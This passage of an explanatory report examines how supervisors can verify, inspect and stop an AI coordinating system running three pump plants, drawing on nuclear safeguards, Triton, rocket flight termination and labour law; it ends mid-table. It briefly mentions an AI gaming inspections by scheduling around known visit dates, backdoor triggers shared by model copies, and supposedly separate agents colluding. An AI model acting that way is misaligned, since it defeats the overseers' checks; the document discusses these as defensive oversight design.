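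Most of these details come from Andon Labs, whose business is finding such failures. The experiments are useful evidence about how today's agents treat staff, but because each agent ran only one site, they are not evidence about instructions that depend on each other across sites.

### When people refuse a machine

The baristas knew what the oven would do to the eggs, had time to argue, and apparently risked little by doing so. Participants in a well-known 2016 experiment had none of these advantages. Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building, then used artificial smoke and a fire alarm to simulate an emergency. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly minutes before. They had to decide quickly, and may have trusted the researchers more than the robot. The result is a warning about emergencies, but we can't predict from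 it how staff will treat a system they have worked with for a year.

Later studies of AI managers have found mixed results. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes an online experiment in which people worked under either an AI or a human manager. The experiment found no significant difference in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or future commitment. Yet in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. In five other studies, some of which used a live manager based on the language model GPT-3, people under algorithmic management reported lower status and more negative emotions.

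People may therefore resent an AI manager and still do what it asks. If a survey shows that staff dislike the coordinating system, the company shouldn't assume that they would stop a bad plan. None of these studies tested whether people refuse a harmful instruction, which is what a supervisor would most like to know.

The cases are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that people refuse more readily when they have facts of their own, some time, and little to lose. The worker at Plant 1 has time, but he has no facts about Plant 2, and each refusal lowers his score.

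### Protections that might help

*Stop-work authority* is a rule that anyone may halt work they believe to be dangerous, without permission or punishment. It works best for dangers that the worker can see. The milling machine at Plant 1 is running normally, so the rule would help only if it also let the worker there refuse to skip a test. It would also have to stop the coordinating system from giving the same job to someone on the next shift who hasn't heard the objection. A refusal should therefore pause the task for everyone until a person has looked at it, even though this will sometimes delay an order unnecessarily.

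That person should be a human manager outside the AI's chain of instructions. If the shift leader gets her targets and information from the coordinating system, a worker who appeals to her will hear the same reason again. She needs access to the customer's order and the normal test procedures, and the power to hold instructions at all three plants. The company should also not judge her by speed alone. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), which tested simulated AI managers on 20 workflows, traced delays to steps where human actions blocked later tasks. If a system's only goal is to finish sooner, removing such steps would serve that goal, even when the steps are useful.

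Workers ask for human contact. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of AI agents that stand in for a particular manager, participants proposed a protected right to "human-only" interactions because not everyone feels able to refuse the agent. The crew member who went back to the old ways also told Lee and colleagues that there had been much less contact with managers and coworkers since the system arrived.

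A right to an explanation would help less with the pump order than it might seem, because the worker at Plant 1 already has an explanation, and it is misleading. He would learn more from a list of every test that the plan has removed, at any plant. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument about how such systems allocate work, because workers wanted to question patterns over time, such as who always gets the same station, and not only single decisions. Explanations also matter more if workers' responses can change the system. At ACG, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, models prescribe the initial machine settings, and operators apply them and refine the models from the results, according to a column in Business Standard. This arrangement gives workers a way to act on their disagreements with the system.

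Letting workers at different sites talk to each other is probably the cheapest protection and, for this mistake, the best. If the worker at Plant 1 phones the assembler at Plant 2 and mentions that he has stopped testing, they will find the problem in a minute, though they still would not catch a misread delivery date. Workers need each other's numbers and permission to call during a shift. Their conversations should also stay outside the system, or they may hesitate to criticise it.

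Protected reporting helps with problems that people notice too late or can't prove. Reports must reach a person without passing through the coordinating system, which might summarise them badly or file them as complaints about workload. Workers also need protection from more than dismissal, because a system that scores them on output can lower their scores for the time they spend reporting a fault.

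### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's directive makes several of these protections law, but only for workers on *digital labour platforms*. To qualify, a platform must provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly at a distance by electronic means. It must also organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor those individuals or make decisions about them.

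| Protection | What the directive requires of platforms |
|---|---|
| Stopping work | No specific right to refuse a job, but a ban on using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health |
| A human manager | Enough trained staff with authority to override automated decisions, and protection from punishment when they do; only a person may suspend or dismiss a worker |
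| Explanation and review | An explanation of automated decisions, a contact person to discuss them with, and a written reply within two weeks if the worker requests a review |
| Contact between workers | A private channel that the platform may not monitor |
| Protected reporting | No adverse treatment for complaints; if the facts suggest a dismissal in retaliation, the platform must generally prove otherwise |

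Platforms must also tell people, by their first working day, what the automated systems decide and which factors matter most. At least every two years, they must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers. The rules on explanation and human oversight generally protect the self-employed too, while those on safety and consultation apply only to people with an employment relationship. The directive also makes that relationship easier to establish by presuming it when the facts, including the use of automated management, indicate direction and control, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

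The pump manufacturer would probably fall outside the directive because it sells pumps and doesn't match customers with individual workers. The rules might still cover part of its work, for instance if it booked individual delivery drivers through its own app. Briefings for companies, including Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* and Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), warn that the definition covers much more than the familiar delivery and taxi apps.

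Even if the directive applied, it would protect the pumps less well than the workers. The worker at Plant 1 could ask why the system had changed his task, but the answer would not have to mention what the system had told Plant 2. The platform could also take two weeks to review the decision, and the ten working days allowed for the order would be over by then.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which relays a count by EUobserver. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Some countries already had their own laws, such as the presumption of employment that Spain introduced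 in 2021 and Belgium in 2023.

In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. The European Commission can take such governments to court, where they risk fines. But Human Rights Watch suspects that some are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive. Employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

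## How can supervisors check what the system reports?

Remote supervisors need more information that hasn't passed through the coordinating system, such as a worker's report that a test was skipped. The system often collects the telemetry, filters out readings that look like noise and summarizes the rest, so supervisors who see only the summary have no independent way to check it.

Suppose Plant 1 mills 60 housings on day 4, and a worker scraps 15 cracked ones. The coordinating system counts milling cycles, so it reports 60 housings and an order on schedule. When the supervisor asks it to confirm the figure, it counts the same cycles again and gets 60. The figure is wrong even though nobody has tampered with anything, and she can find the mistake only through a source that counts good housings, such as the worker or a scale at the loading bay.

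Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the observed state of the world with the goal, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. They call a system's autonomy verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm the result, the important side effects and whether the system followed the rules. Across the systems they reviewed, they found stronger evidence that AI could take more kinds of action than evidence that anyone could check those actions.

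An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyses oversight as security engineers would analyse a computer program, by mapping where data flows and looking for ways to corrupt it. In this map, overseers get their operating data from the AI system, so an intruder who alters that data can mislead them without touching a machine. The map also includes a path for users to report problems directly to the overseers. A customer who phones about a cracked pump is using such a path, but the call comes only after the pump has left the factory.

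The pump manufacturer could add five checks of its own.

| Remedy | Input | Check | Who receives the result | Likely false alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors | Electricity use, weights or images, sent over another network | Do they match the reported output? | Remote supervisor | Blunt tools, dirty cameras | Equipment and upkeep at every site |
| Protected log | Instructions, approvals and changes of settings | Has anyone altered or removed an entry? | An auditor outside the planning team | Lost connections, software updates | Time to read it |
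| Plans against results | The customer's order, the plan and a count of the goods | Do dates, tests and quantities agree? | Production managers and the person responsible for the shared plan | Goods still on the road, measurement errors | Stock counts that interrupt work |
| Cross-site alarms | Measurements from all three plants | Is this combination unusual? | Remote supervisor | Holidays, hot weather, new products | The supervisor's attention |
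| Unannounced inspection | What an inspector sees and measures | Does the plant match its records? | A manager whom the company doesn't judge on output | A visit halfway through a change of tools | Wages, travel and disruption |

### Sensors on a separate channel

An electricity meter on the milling machine, with its own mobile connection, would give the supervisor a second source for checking output. Suppose the machine uses 4 kWh for each housing and 40 kWh a day for everything else. On a day with 60 housings, the meter should show 280 kWh. If the coordinating system reports 60 housings but the meter shows 200 kWh, the machine probably made only about 40 housings.

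The electricity meter wouldn't reveal the 15 cracked housings, because milling a bad housing takes as much electricity as milling a good one. To catch those, the company would have to weigh what leaves on the lorry. A separate sensor helps only with mistakes it can measure, so the company should first decide which false reports would do the most harm.

The meter's readings also have to reach the supervisor's screen through a separate channel. If they pass through the site controller, one fault can corrupt both the readings and the system's own report, and malicious software can replace the readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. The coordinating system may read the meter, but it should not be able to change the readings or decide whether the supervisor sees them.

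When the two sources disagree, the supervisor doesn't know which is wrong. A blunt tool or a machine left idling overnight increases power use. She could ignore gaps of less than 40 kWh, but then she would miss a shortfall of up to ten housings. Regular maintenance matters too, since staff will soon ignore a meter that is often wrong.

### Logs that the system cannot edit

A log lets people find out later what the coordinating system did and what information it had at the time. It should include every instruction, the data it was based on, any human approval and any change to the system's permissions. The system can add entries but should not be able to edit or delete them.

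Software can make tampering visible by giving each entry a *hash*, a short code that it calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. This links the entries in a chain. If someone changes "60 housings" to "45 housings" in Monday's entry, the hash no longer matches, and the chain breaks from that point on. An intruder with full access could recalculate the whole chain. To make this detectable, the company should send the latest hash every hour to a computer that the coordinating system can't alter, such as one at its auditor's office.

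An unbroken chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. If the coordinating system recorded 60 good housings when there were 45, the log preserves the mistake. It also can't reveal an instruction the system never recorded. Each site controller should therefore keep its own log of the instructions it receives, so that an auditor can compare the two. Most mismatches will come from dropped connections and unsynchronized clocks, but an instruction that appears only in the site controller's log warrants a phone call the same day.

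Storing the log is cheap, but paying an auditor to check all of it would be expensive. She could instead trace 20 random instructions a week from the customer's order to the machine. The company also has to restrict who can read the log, because such a detailed record helps an intruder and may include every pause a worker takes.

### Comparing plans with results

Supervisors can make some comparisons without new equipment. Checking the plan against the customer's order and the normal list of tests would have exposed the misread due date and the skipped tests. The supervisor has to use the original order, because the copy inside the coordinating system may contain the mistake.

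It is also useful to count the goods at both ends of a delivery. If Plant 1 reports sending 60 housings and Plant 2 unloads 45, both production managers should hear about it that morning. A lorry stuck in traffic will also cause a mismatch, so somebody should ask where it is before stopping anything.

For materials that people weigh instead of count, the company could borrow a method from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are using nuclear material for forbidden purposes. Suppose Plant 1 starts the month with 1,000 kg of metal, receives 5,000 kg, ships 4,700 kg as housings and scrap, and ends with 1,270 kg.

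opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = unexplained difference

1,000 + 5,000 − 4,700 − 1,270 = 30 kg

Nuclear specialists call the result *material unaccounted for*, or MUF. According to the US Department of Energy (DOE), it should be zero for countable items, and any other figure is a reason to investigate. For loose or liquid material, some difference is normal because no measurement is exact. The company should therefore look for even one missing housing out of the 600, but whether a 30 kg shortfall in metal indicates a real loss depends on how accurately the plant weighs.

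### Is 30 kg a lot?

The *standard error* is the typical size of the measurement error in the final figure. If it is 10 kg, the 30 kg difference is three standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 370 months, so the company should look for the metal. If the standard error is 40 kg, nearly half of all months would show a difference that large with nothing missing, so the 30 kg is uninformative.

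Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to accounting software from an American research laboratory, explains how to calculate the standard error. A random error varies from one measurement to the next, while a systematic error, such as a badly calibrated scale, persists. If r and s are the typical random and systematic errors as fractions of each quantity, and are the same for all four quantities, the formula becomes:

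(standard error)² = (opening² + receipts² + shipments² + closing²) × (r² + s²) − 2 × opening × closing × s²

The last term is included because the plant weighs its opening and closing stock on the same scale, so part of the systematic error cancels. The standard error is 9.8 kg when r and s are both 0.1 per cent, and 39 kg when both are 0.4 per cent. Almost all of this error comes from receipts and shipments, which are much larger than the stock, so a better scale at the loading bay would reduce the error more than a more careful stocktake.

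Independent errors at different sites partly cancel when the sites' figures are added. If each of the three plants has a standard error of 10 kg, the standard error of their total is the square root of 10² + 10² + 10², or about 17 kg. But a shared error adds up in full, so if the same software overstates every delivery and adds 10 kg to the difference at each plant, the total is wrong by 30 kg.

Research by Avenhaus and Jaech, described by Sandia National Laboratories, found that dividing sites into small areas and checking each one often doesn't improve the chance of detecting a loss spread over several areas or periods, and can reduce it. For example, suppose 30 kg goes missing from the pump plants in a month, each plant has an independent standard error of 10 kg, and the company accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of months.

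| Where the 30 kg goes missing | Chance of detection with one combined check | Chance of detection with three separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg at each plant | 53% | 34% |
| 30 kg at one plant | 53% | 82% |

Checking the three plants separately gives three chances of a false alarm, so each check needs a higher threshold, and a loss of 10 kg easily stays below it. But a large loss at one plant is easier to see in that plant's own figures than in the total, and the separate figures also show which plant to investigate. The company should therefore calculate both the separate figures and the total, and allow for the extra false alarms.

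All this assumes that the figures have not been falsified. If the coordinating system keeps the stock records, it could hide the difference by entering a closing stock of 1,300 kg. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how nuclear inspectors guard against such falsification. An inspector remeasures a sample of items and compares the results with the facility's figures. Suppose the records list 100 crates of 13 kg each. If the inspector weighs ten at random and they average 12.7 kg, the whole stock is probably about 30 kg short. But if three crates are each missing 10 kg and the rest are full, a sample of ten has only a 27 per cent chance of including any of the three.

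The method also can't detect misuse that leaves the quantities unchanged. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear safeguards, gives the example of a country that secretly makes plutonium in an inspected reactor by irradiating undeclared uranium and then removing it. The declared material could still balance, because the undeclared uranium never entered the accounts.

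If someone brought his own metal into Plant 1 and used the milling machine at night, the metal account would still balance, though the electricity meter might show the extra use. Comparing the weight of materials also cannot show that a pump missed its pressure test.

The list of sites can also be incomplete. In the 1990s, the discovery of nuclear activities at undeclared locations led the IAEA to consider a country's nuclear activities as a whole, rather than mainly the sites it had declared. Similarly, if a coordinating system can order parts from outside workshops, the accounts of the three plants may be correct while the faulty work happens at a fourth site. Supervisors should therefore check the company's payments as well as its stock.

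### Alarms for unusual combinations

The misread due date, day 21 instead of day 12, lowered the daily targets at all three plants. A slow day at one plant is ordinary, but three plants rarely slow down together without a reason. An alarm for simultaneous slowdowns would prompt the supervisor to check the customer's order, where she could find the error in a minute. If the customer had agreed to a later date, the false alarm would have taken only a minute of her time.

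People can write such alarms as rules if they know what to look for. *Anomaly detection* software instead learns from past data how measurements usually move together, and raises an alarm when they depart too far from that pattern. This can reveal combinations of measurements that nobody thought to write a rule for. The software can also raise an alarm whenever the company launches a new product, and may treat an old fault as normal if the fault was present in the past data.

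Software with a high detection rate can still raise more false alarms than a supervisor can check. Suppose it checks each plant once a minute and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal checks. Three plants need 4,320 checks a day, so the supervisor receives about 43 false alarms a day. If the three plants together have one real fault a month and the software always catches it, only about one alarm in 1,300 is real.

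The company could raise the threshold until 0.01 per cent of normal checks cause an alarm. That leaves 13 false alarms a month, which one person can investigate. If the software then catches 70 per cent of faults, about one alarm in 20 is real. The higher threshold is probably better, even though it misses more faults, because the supervisor would probably stop reading the alarms under the lower one. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) likewise warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that a continuous stream of AI-generated alerts can overwhelm operators, especially when the stakes are high or time is short.

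A company that buys such software should therefore ask how many false alarms it produces per day at the same setting that gave the advertised detection rate. It should also ask how soon the software detects a fault. If a pump line runs badly for ten hours, an alarm in the last minute may count as a success in a test, although it would be of little use to the supervisor. The best test would be a drill with harmless faults at the company's own plants.

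### Using one AI to check another

A second AI could read far more telemetry than a person can and pass on only what looks important, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the coordinating system makes a serious mistake in one plan out of 100, and an independent checker misses one in ten of these. Then one plan in 1,000 has an undetected mistake. But if the checker is a similar model and shares the flaw that causes half the mistakes, it misses all of those and a tenth of the others, leaving undetected mistakes in 5.5 plans per 1,000.

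If a company uses a second AI system to check the first, it would struggle to tell from the checker's record whether the two share weaknesses, because they would agree most of the time either way. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI which relies on past data struggles with new situations, including failures that spread from one part of an infrastructure to another. Two models trained on similar data may therefore fail together in the emergency for which the company wanted a second opinion. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger in a model that otherwise seems to work normally, and two copies of that model would share the trigger.

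Researchers have also found supposedly separate AI agents coordinating with one another, so a company can't assume that two agents are independent just because it set them up separately.

Buying the checker from another supplier helps, but giving it different information matters at least as much. Two different models will both accept day 21 if they read it in the coordinating system's summary. The checker should get the customer's original order and the readings from the separate sensors, and it should have no power to change the plan. Some checks don't need AI. A few lines of ordinary code can compare two dates, and if a person has typed in the date from the original order, the code won't repeat a language model's misreading of it.

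The company can test the checker by mixing faulty plans with the real ones before any of them reach the plants. People should write at least some of the faulty plans, because a model similar to the checker may invent only mistakes that the checker already recognises. The supervisor also needs to look at a random selection of the telemetry that the checker dismissed, because if she reads only its warnings, she is again relying on a filter.

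### Unannounced visits and resident inspectors

An inspector who arrives without warning can weigh the crates, watch a pressure test and ask the night worker what has changed. If the plant skips a test on a quarter of its working days, one visit on a random day has a 25 per cent chance of catching it, and four visits have a 68 per cent chance. The coordinating system should not plan these visits or book the travel. If it has the dates, it can schedule the work so that those days look normal. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the system may treat an inspection as another interruption to plan around.

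The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, assigns at least two *resident inspectors* to each American nuclear power plant. It had about 150 in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and reactor construction sites. According to the NRC, the inspectors at power plants work there full-time, year-round, and have an office on site. Every day they check how the plant meets safety requirements, for instance by visiting the control room, reading the operators' logs or watching repairs. They sometimes inspect at night or at weekends, and employees can bring them allegations about safety.

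Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work close to a nuclear plant's machines but report to the NRC, not the company that runs the plant. This independence makes them a relevant example, although they do not supervise a coordinating system. The NRC explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives them the authority to inspect. They tell the plant's managers about problems, and the NRC can take enforcement action if the problems are serious enough. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, the agency publishes its assessments every quarter, so outsiders can see what the inspectors found.

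Inspectors who live near a plant and see the same people every day may come to share their view of it. NRC (1997) said their objectivity had been one of its primary concerns since the programme began. The agency discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors, and limits them to seven years at one plant. The pump manufacturer could easily copy the time limit, but an inspector it employed would still depend on it for her next job.

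Two inspectors working 40-hour weeks at a nuclear plant would cover less than half of the 168 hours in a week, even if their shifts never overlapped. They also rely partly on logs written by the plant's own operators. *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (Lochbaum, 2015) cites an official survey in which only about half of the resident inspectors felt adequately supported by their agency.

In March 2026, Nilsen reported on a proposal to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours by 40 per cent (*Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). Emergency preparedness would lose 56 per cent and reactor safety 30 per cent. Officials said the change would not affect the resident inspectors. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended it by saying that mature programmes "don't yield a lot of findings". An NRC employee replied, in effect, that inspectors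 had found significant problems that the plants themselves had missed.

Groom may be right about some inspections, but a low number of findings is weak evidence that a check is unnecessary. Plants may keep good records partly because they expect somebody to read them. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, pointed to Fukushima, where "self-inspections" overlooked safety problems before the 2011 disaster. A better test is to reduce inspections at a few sites first and see whether faults increase, though serious nuclear faults are so rare that the test could take years.

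By September the NRC had "rebaselined" its reactor oversight, according to a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. The letter asked the agency to justify the requirements it had changed or removed. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell telling senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined. An inspection programme can keep its rules and authority but lose the experienced staff who know where to look.

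The pump manufacturer would struggle to justify two full-time inspectors at each plant. It could instead hire one inspector for all three, who chooses her own dates and reports to a director who isn't responsible for output. She should visit every plant, because an inspector who knew only Plant 1 would accept the claim that Plant 2 tests the finished pumps. On each visit she could bring the customer's order and a list of what the other plants had told her, and check both against the work she sees.

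## How can people stop or take over a system that runs several sites?

Finding a fault helps only if someone can then stop the right machines before they do damage. For any kind of failure, this depends on one comparison:

detection + decision + transmission + stopping < time until harm

Suppose a housing works loose in its clamp at Plant 1 and will fly out of the milling machine after 30 seconds. The remote supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice the vibration on her screen and 30 to decide what it means. Her command takes 1 second to arrive, and the spindle takes 5 to stop. The total is 56 seconds, which is 26 seconds too late. The night worker hears the rattle within 5 seconds, decides in 2 and presses a button wired straight to the machine. The spindle again takes 5 seconds to stop, so his total is 12 seconds.

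A faster network would save the supervisor 1 second at most. An alarm that identifies the fault could save much more, because she spends 50 of her 56 seconds noticing the fault and deciding what to do. If she is busy with Plant 3 when the alarm appears, the wait counts as detection time.

Some harm happens too quickly for either of them. A robot arm might reach a worker's hand half a second after he leans in. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, only 0.2 seconds remain to trigger the stop, which is too little time for a person to see the danger and react. Only an *interlock* is fast enough. This is an automatic device that stops or blocks a machine under a set condition, such as an open guard. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise reserve fully automatic action for jobs where people are too slow, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds.

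The misread delivery date would take days to do harm, and the supervisor can correct it in minutes. Other failures may leave less time, so the company has to compare the time to harm with the time people need to respond for each kind of failure. It should use slow response times and fast times to harm, because averages leave out cases such as a night when the supervisor is on another call.

### What a stop button does

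An emergency stop is a safety function that a person starts with a single action, usually pressing a red button. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that engineers class it as a complementary measure because it does not prevent anyone from being exposed to the danger. A factory with emergency stops still needs guards and interlocks.

When someone presses the button, a machine can stop in different ways. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories*. The times and machines in the right-hand column are invented.

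| Stop category | What happens to the power | Example at the pump plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately, and the machine stops uncontrolled | The spindle coasts for 40 seconds; a lifting magnet drops its load |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped under control, then goes off | The motor brakes the spindle in 5 seconds, then loses power |
| 2 | It stays on after a controlled stop | A robot pauses with a housing in its grip, ready to continue |

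Category 0 would fail with the loose housing. Nothing would brake the spindle, so the worker would need 5 + 2 + 0 + 40 = 47 seconds. Category 1 would reduce that to 12 seconds, but it relies on a working motor drive, so the safety layer should cut the power after a few seconds even if the spindle is still turning. Another Control Design article treats emergency stops as category 1, while ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from a robot manual, allows either 0 or 1. The right choice depends on whether the machine is more dangerous with power or without it.

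A stop also has priority over a start, according to a guide to the standard by Kollmorgen, a maker of motor drives. If the coordinating system sends "mill 60 housings" while someone is keeping the machine stopped, the machine must stay still.

Stopping a machine doesn't stop the coordinating system, which may treat the idle machine as a shortage and order housings from an outside workshop. Switching off the coordinating system doesn't stop the machines either, because each site controller can carry on with its last instructions. Someone who wants to stop both has to stop each separately.

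### Triton and the unprotected safety layer

All of these stops depend on a working safety layer. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety layer of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved through the plant's office and control networks to its safety controllers, the computers that shut the process down in an emergency. They then installed Triton, malicious software that gave them complete remote control of the safety system.

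The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the attackers wanted the plant to be able to run dangerously while appearing normal. Prosecutors have not proven this in court. The plant escaped harm partly through luck, because bugs in Triton led several safety controllers to detect an anomaly and bring the plant to a safe state. Better-written malware might have left the controllers running but useless, and nobody would have known until the plant needed them.

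Some of the controllers accepted new code only after someone turned a physical key to "program". Dark Reading reports that others were already in that mode when the attackers found them. Leaving the key in that position may save an engineer a trip to the controller, but it removes the protection.

The FBI recommends putting the safety layer on an isolated network, locking cabinets, checking the keys regularly and showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. It also recommends a one-way gateway that lets readings out of the safety layer but lets no commands in. At the pump manufacturer, the coordinating system could then detect that a guard was open at Plant 1 but could not mark it as closed.

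These precautions require an engineer to visit each plant to change a safety rule, but the danger remains. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that intruders disabled shutdown and alarm functions in industrial controllers without operators receiving a warning.

Ordinary wear can also disable a safety layer without anyone noticing. Suppose a door interlock fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average. If staff test it every year, a failure lasts about six months on average before a test reveals it, so the interlock is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. If they test it every five years, it is out of action about 5 per cent of the time. These tests matter most for a safety layer that never has to act, because nothing else would reveal the fault.

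### From range safety officers to automatic termination

Rocket ranges have already handed an urgent stop decision from people to machines. A *flight termination system* destroys a rocket that goes off course before it can hit people on the ground. For decades, range safety officers gave the command at American ranges. Colonel Pat Youngson of the US Space Force says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that this took a whole room of staff, who "would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket". At a 2014 launch from Wallops, Virginia, an officer triggered the system before a failed supply rocket hit the ground, according to Defense Daily.

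Ground staff have three to five seconds to abort a rocket flight, according to Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. Sending the command takes part of that time, so they have only 2.5 seconds to read the data and decide. According to NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, automation saves three to five seconds. A rocket travelling at 1 km a second covers 3 to 5 km in that time, so an automatic system can let it fly closer to the edge of its permitted area before destroying it.

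The automatic system is a small box on the rocket. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* explains that range safety officials decide the rules before the flight. Staff then load the rules into the box before launch. During the flight, the box uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to find the rocket's position and checks it against the rules. If the rocket breaks a rule, the box ends the flight. People still decide whether the rocket may launch, and they investigate if something goes wrong.

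The system first flew in *shadow mode*, in which it made decisions but could not act on them. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* reports that it first had the authority to act on a SpaceX launch in February 2017. The Space Force later set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for rockets at its ranges to use the system, according to another Defense Daily article. Marzolf (2025) calls such systems standard in American space launches, but argues that test ranges for modern military systems have fallen behind the technology they test.

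A few shadow flights are weak evidence of reliability. NASA requires the box to work 99.9 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating that by flights alone would take nearly 3,000 successes in a row. NASA's 2019 slides list four shadow flights on one company's rocket, with one more to come before real use, so the developers relied on hundreds of other tests. Shadow flights are better at revealing whether the box would have destroyed a healthy rocket.

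On the first Starship test flight, in April 2023, the automatic system gave the destruct command after the rocket left its expected path, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", according to a letter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023). Fortune (2023) reports that Elon Musk put the delay at nearly a minute. Shadow flights would not find this fault, because the decision was automatic and the command was transmitted almost instantly, but the rocket took too long to break up. A factory should likewise measure stopping time to the moment the machine is still, rather than to the moment the controller sends the command.

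The ranges' experience supports automating a narrow decision with rules that people write beforehand, but not letting a coordinating system decide for itself when to stop. The ranges also wanted to save money and launch more often, so their choice doesn't prove that the machine judges better than an officer. But one of their reasons, the need to handle several vehicles at once, also applies to systems that run many sites. Lisa Valencia, who managed NASA's project, told Mobility Engineering that a range used to handle one rocket at a time, or two at most with its backup. Now each rocket or returning booster can carry its own box, much as each pump plant should have its own safety layer.

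The safe way to stop a machine can depend on whether people are inside it. If the flight termination system on an uncrewed rocket is faulty, designers generally prefer that it destroy the rocket rather than do nothing. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that on a crewed rocket, a single fault must not destroy the vehicle, and the system may have to wait while the crew escapes. Similarly, the right way to stop an empty robot cell at Plant 2 could trap a worker if someone were inside.

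### Controls that act before an emergency

Stopping a factory is a drastic step, and operators who have no other option will hesitate to take it. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed a less drastic option, the *Simplex* design, in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the process while it stays well inside its safety limits. When the process nears a limit, a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified takes over and keeps it running, though less efficiently.

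Suppose an AI model controls the oven that hardens the rubber hoses at Plant 3, and the oven must never exceed 180°C. A monitor checks the temperature every second. The temperature can rise by 2°C between checks, and by another 6°C from stored heat after the heater goes off. The simple controller, in this case a thermostat, must therefore take over at:

180 − 6 − 2 = 172°C

If the monitor reads just under 172°C, the next reading is at most just under 174°C. The thermostat then cuts the heater, and the temperature peaks just below 180°C. The thermostat works without analyzing the AI model, but the design fails if the thermometer is wrong or the oven heats faster than the engineers assumed.

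Simplex is harder to apply to the coordinating system because a production plan has no physical quantity, such as temperature, to measure. The company could write a few fixed rules, such as that the delivery date must match the original order and that no test may be removed. If a new plan breaks a rule, the plants would follow the last plan that a manager approved. The rules catch only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and an old plan can be dangerous if conditions have changed.

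Speed limits give people and interlocks more time to act. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A robot cart that slows by 1 m/s every second needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s but only 0.5 m from 1 m/s. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds raises these distances to 2.4 m and 0.7 m. If a worker steps out 1.5 m ahead, only the slower cart stops in time. Area limits keep the cart out of aisles where people walk. Both kinds of limit belong in the safety layer, where the coordinating system cannot change them to save time.

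The company could limit the plan in a similar way by requiring approval for any change of more than 10 per cent in a plant's daily output. If the coordinating system misread the delivery date during a revision, it would cut Plant 1's target by about half, and that cut would need approval. But seven successive cuts of 9 per cent would also nearly halve the target, and none of them would need approval, so the limit should apply to the total change since a manager last approved the plan.

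Permissions can also expire unless someone renews them. Suppose each site's controller accepts instructions from the coordinating system only while a permission is valid, and a manager must renew that permission every eight hours. If nobody renews it, the site finishes the work in its machines and goes to a safe state. A manager who loses the connection to the site can still stop it, because the permission will expire.

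Shorter permissions reduce the time a plant can run unwatched, but they require more renewals. With eight-hour permissions, three plants need nine renewals a day, and each plant could run unwatched for up to eight hours. Ten-minute permissions would cut that limit to ten minutes but require 432 renewals a day, and managers would soon approve them without looking. The coordinating system must not be able to renew its own permissions. Renewals should also fall at different times for each plant. Otherwise, one manager who overslept would stop all three plants at once, which is a common-cause failure.

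A permission can be limited in scope as well as in time. One for "up to 60 housings, each with a crack test" would have blocked the instruction to skip the test. Zhu and Cai list such permissions, tied to particular capabilities, as a subject for further research, so they are not yet a proven method for AI systems. Zhu and Cai also warn against confusing an AI system's memory or conversation with its lasting authority. If a manager closes a session with the coordinating system, the system's passwords may still work, and another program may be using them.

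### Stopping plants that depend on each other

A single "stop everything" button is tempting, but the three plants need different things from it. The times here are again invented.

| Plant | What a sudden loss of power could do | Safe state | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
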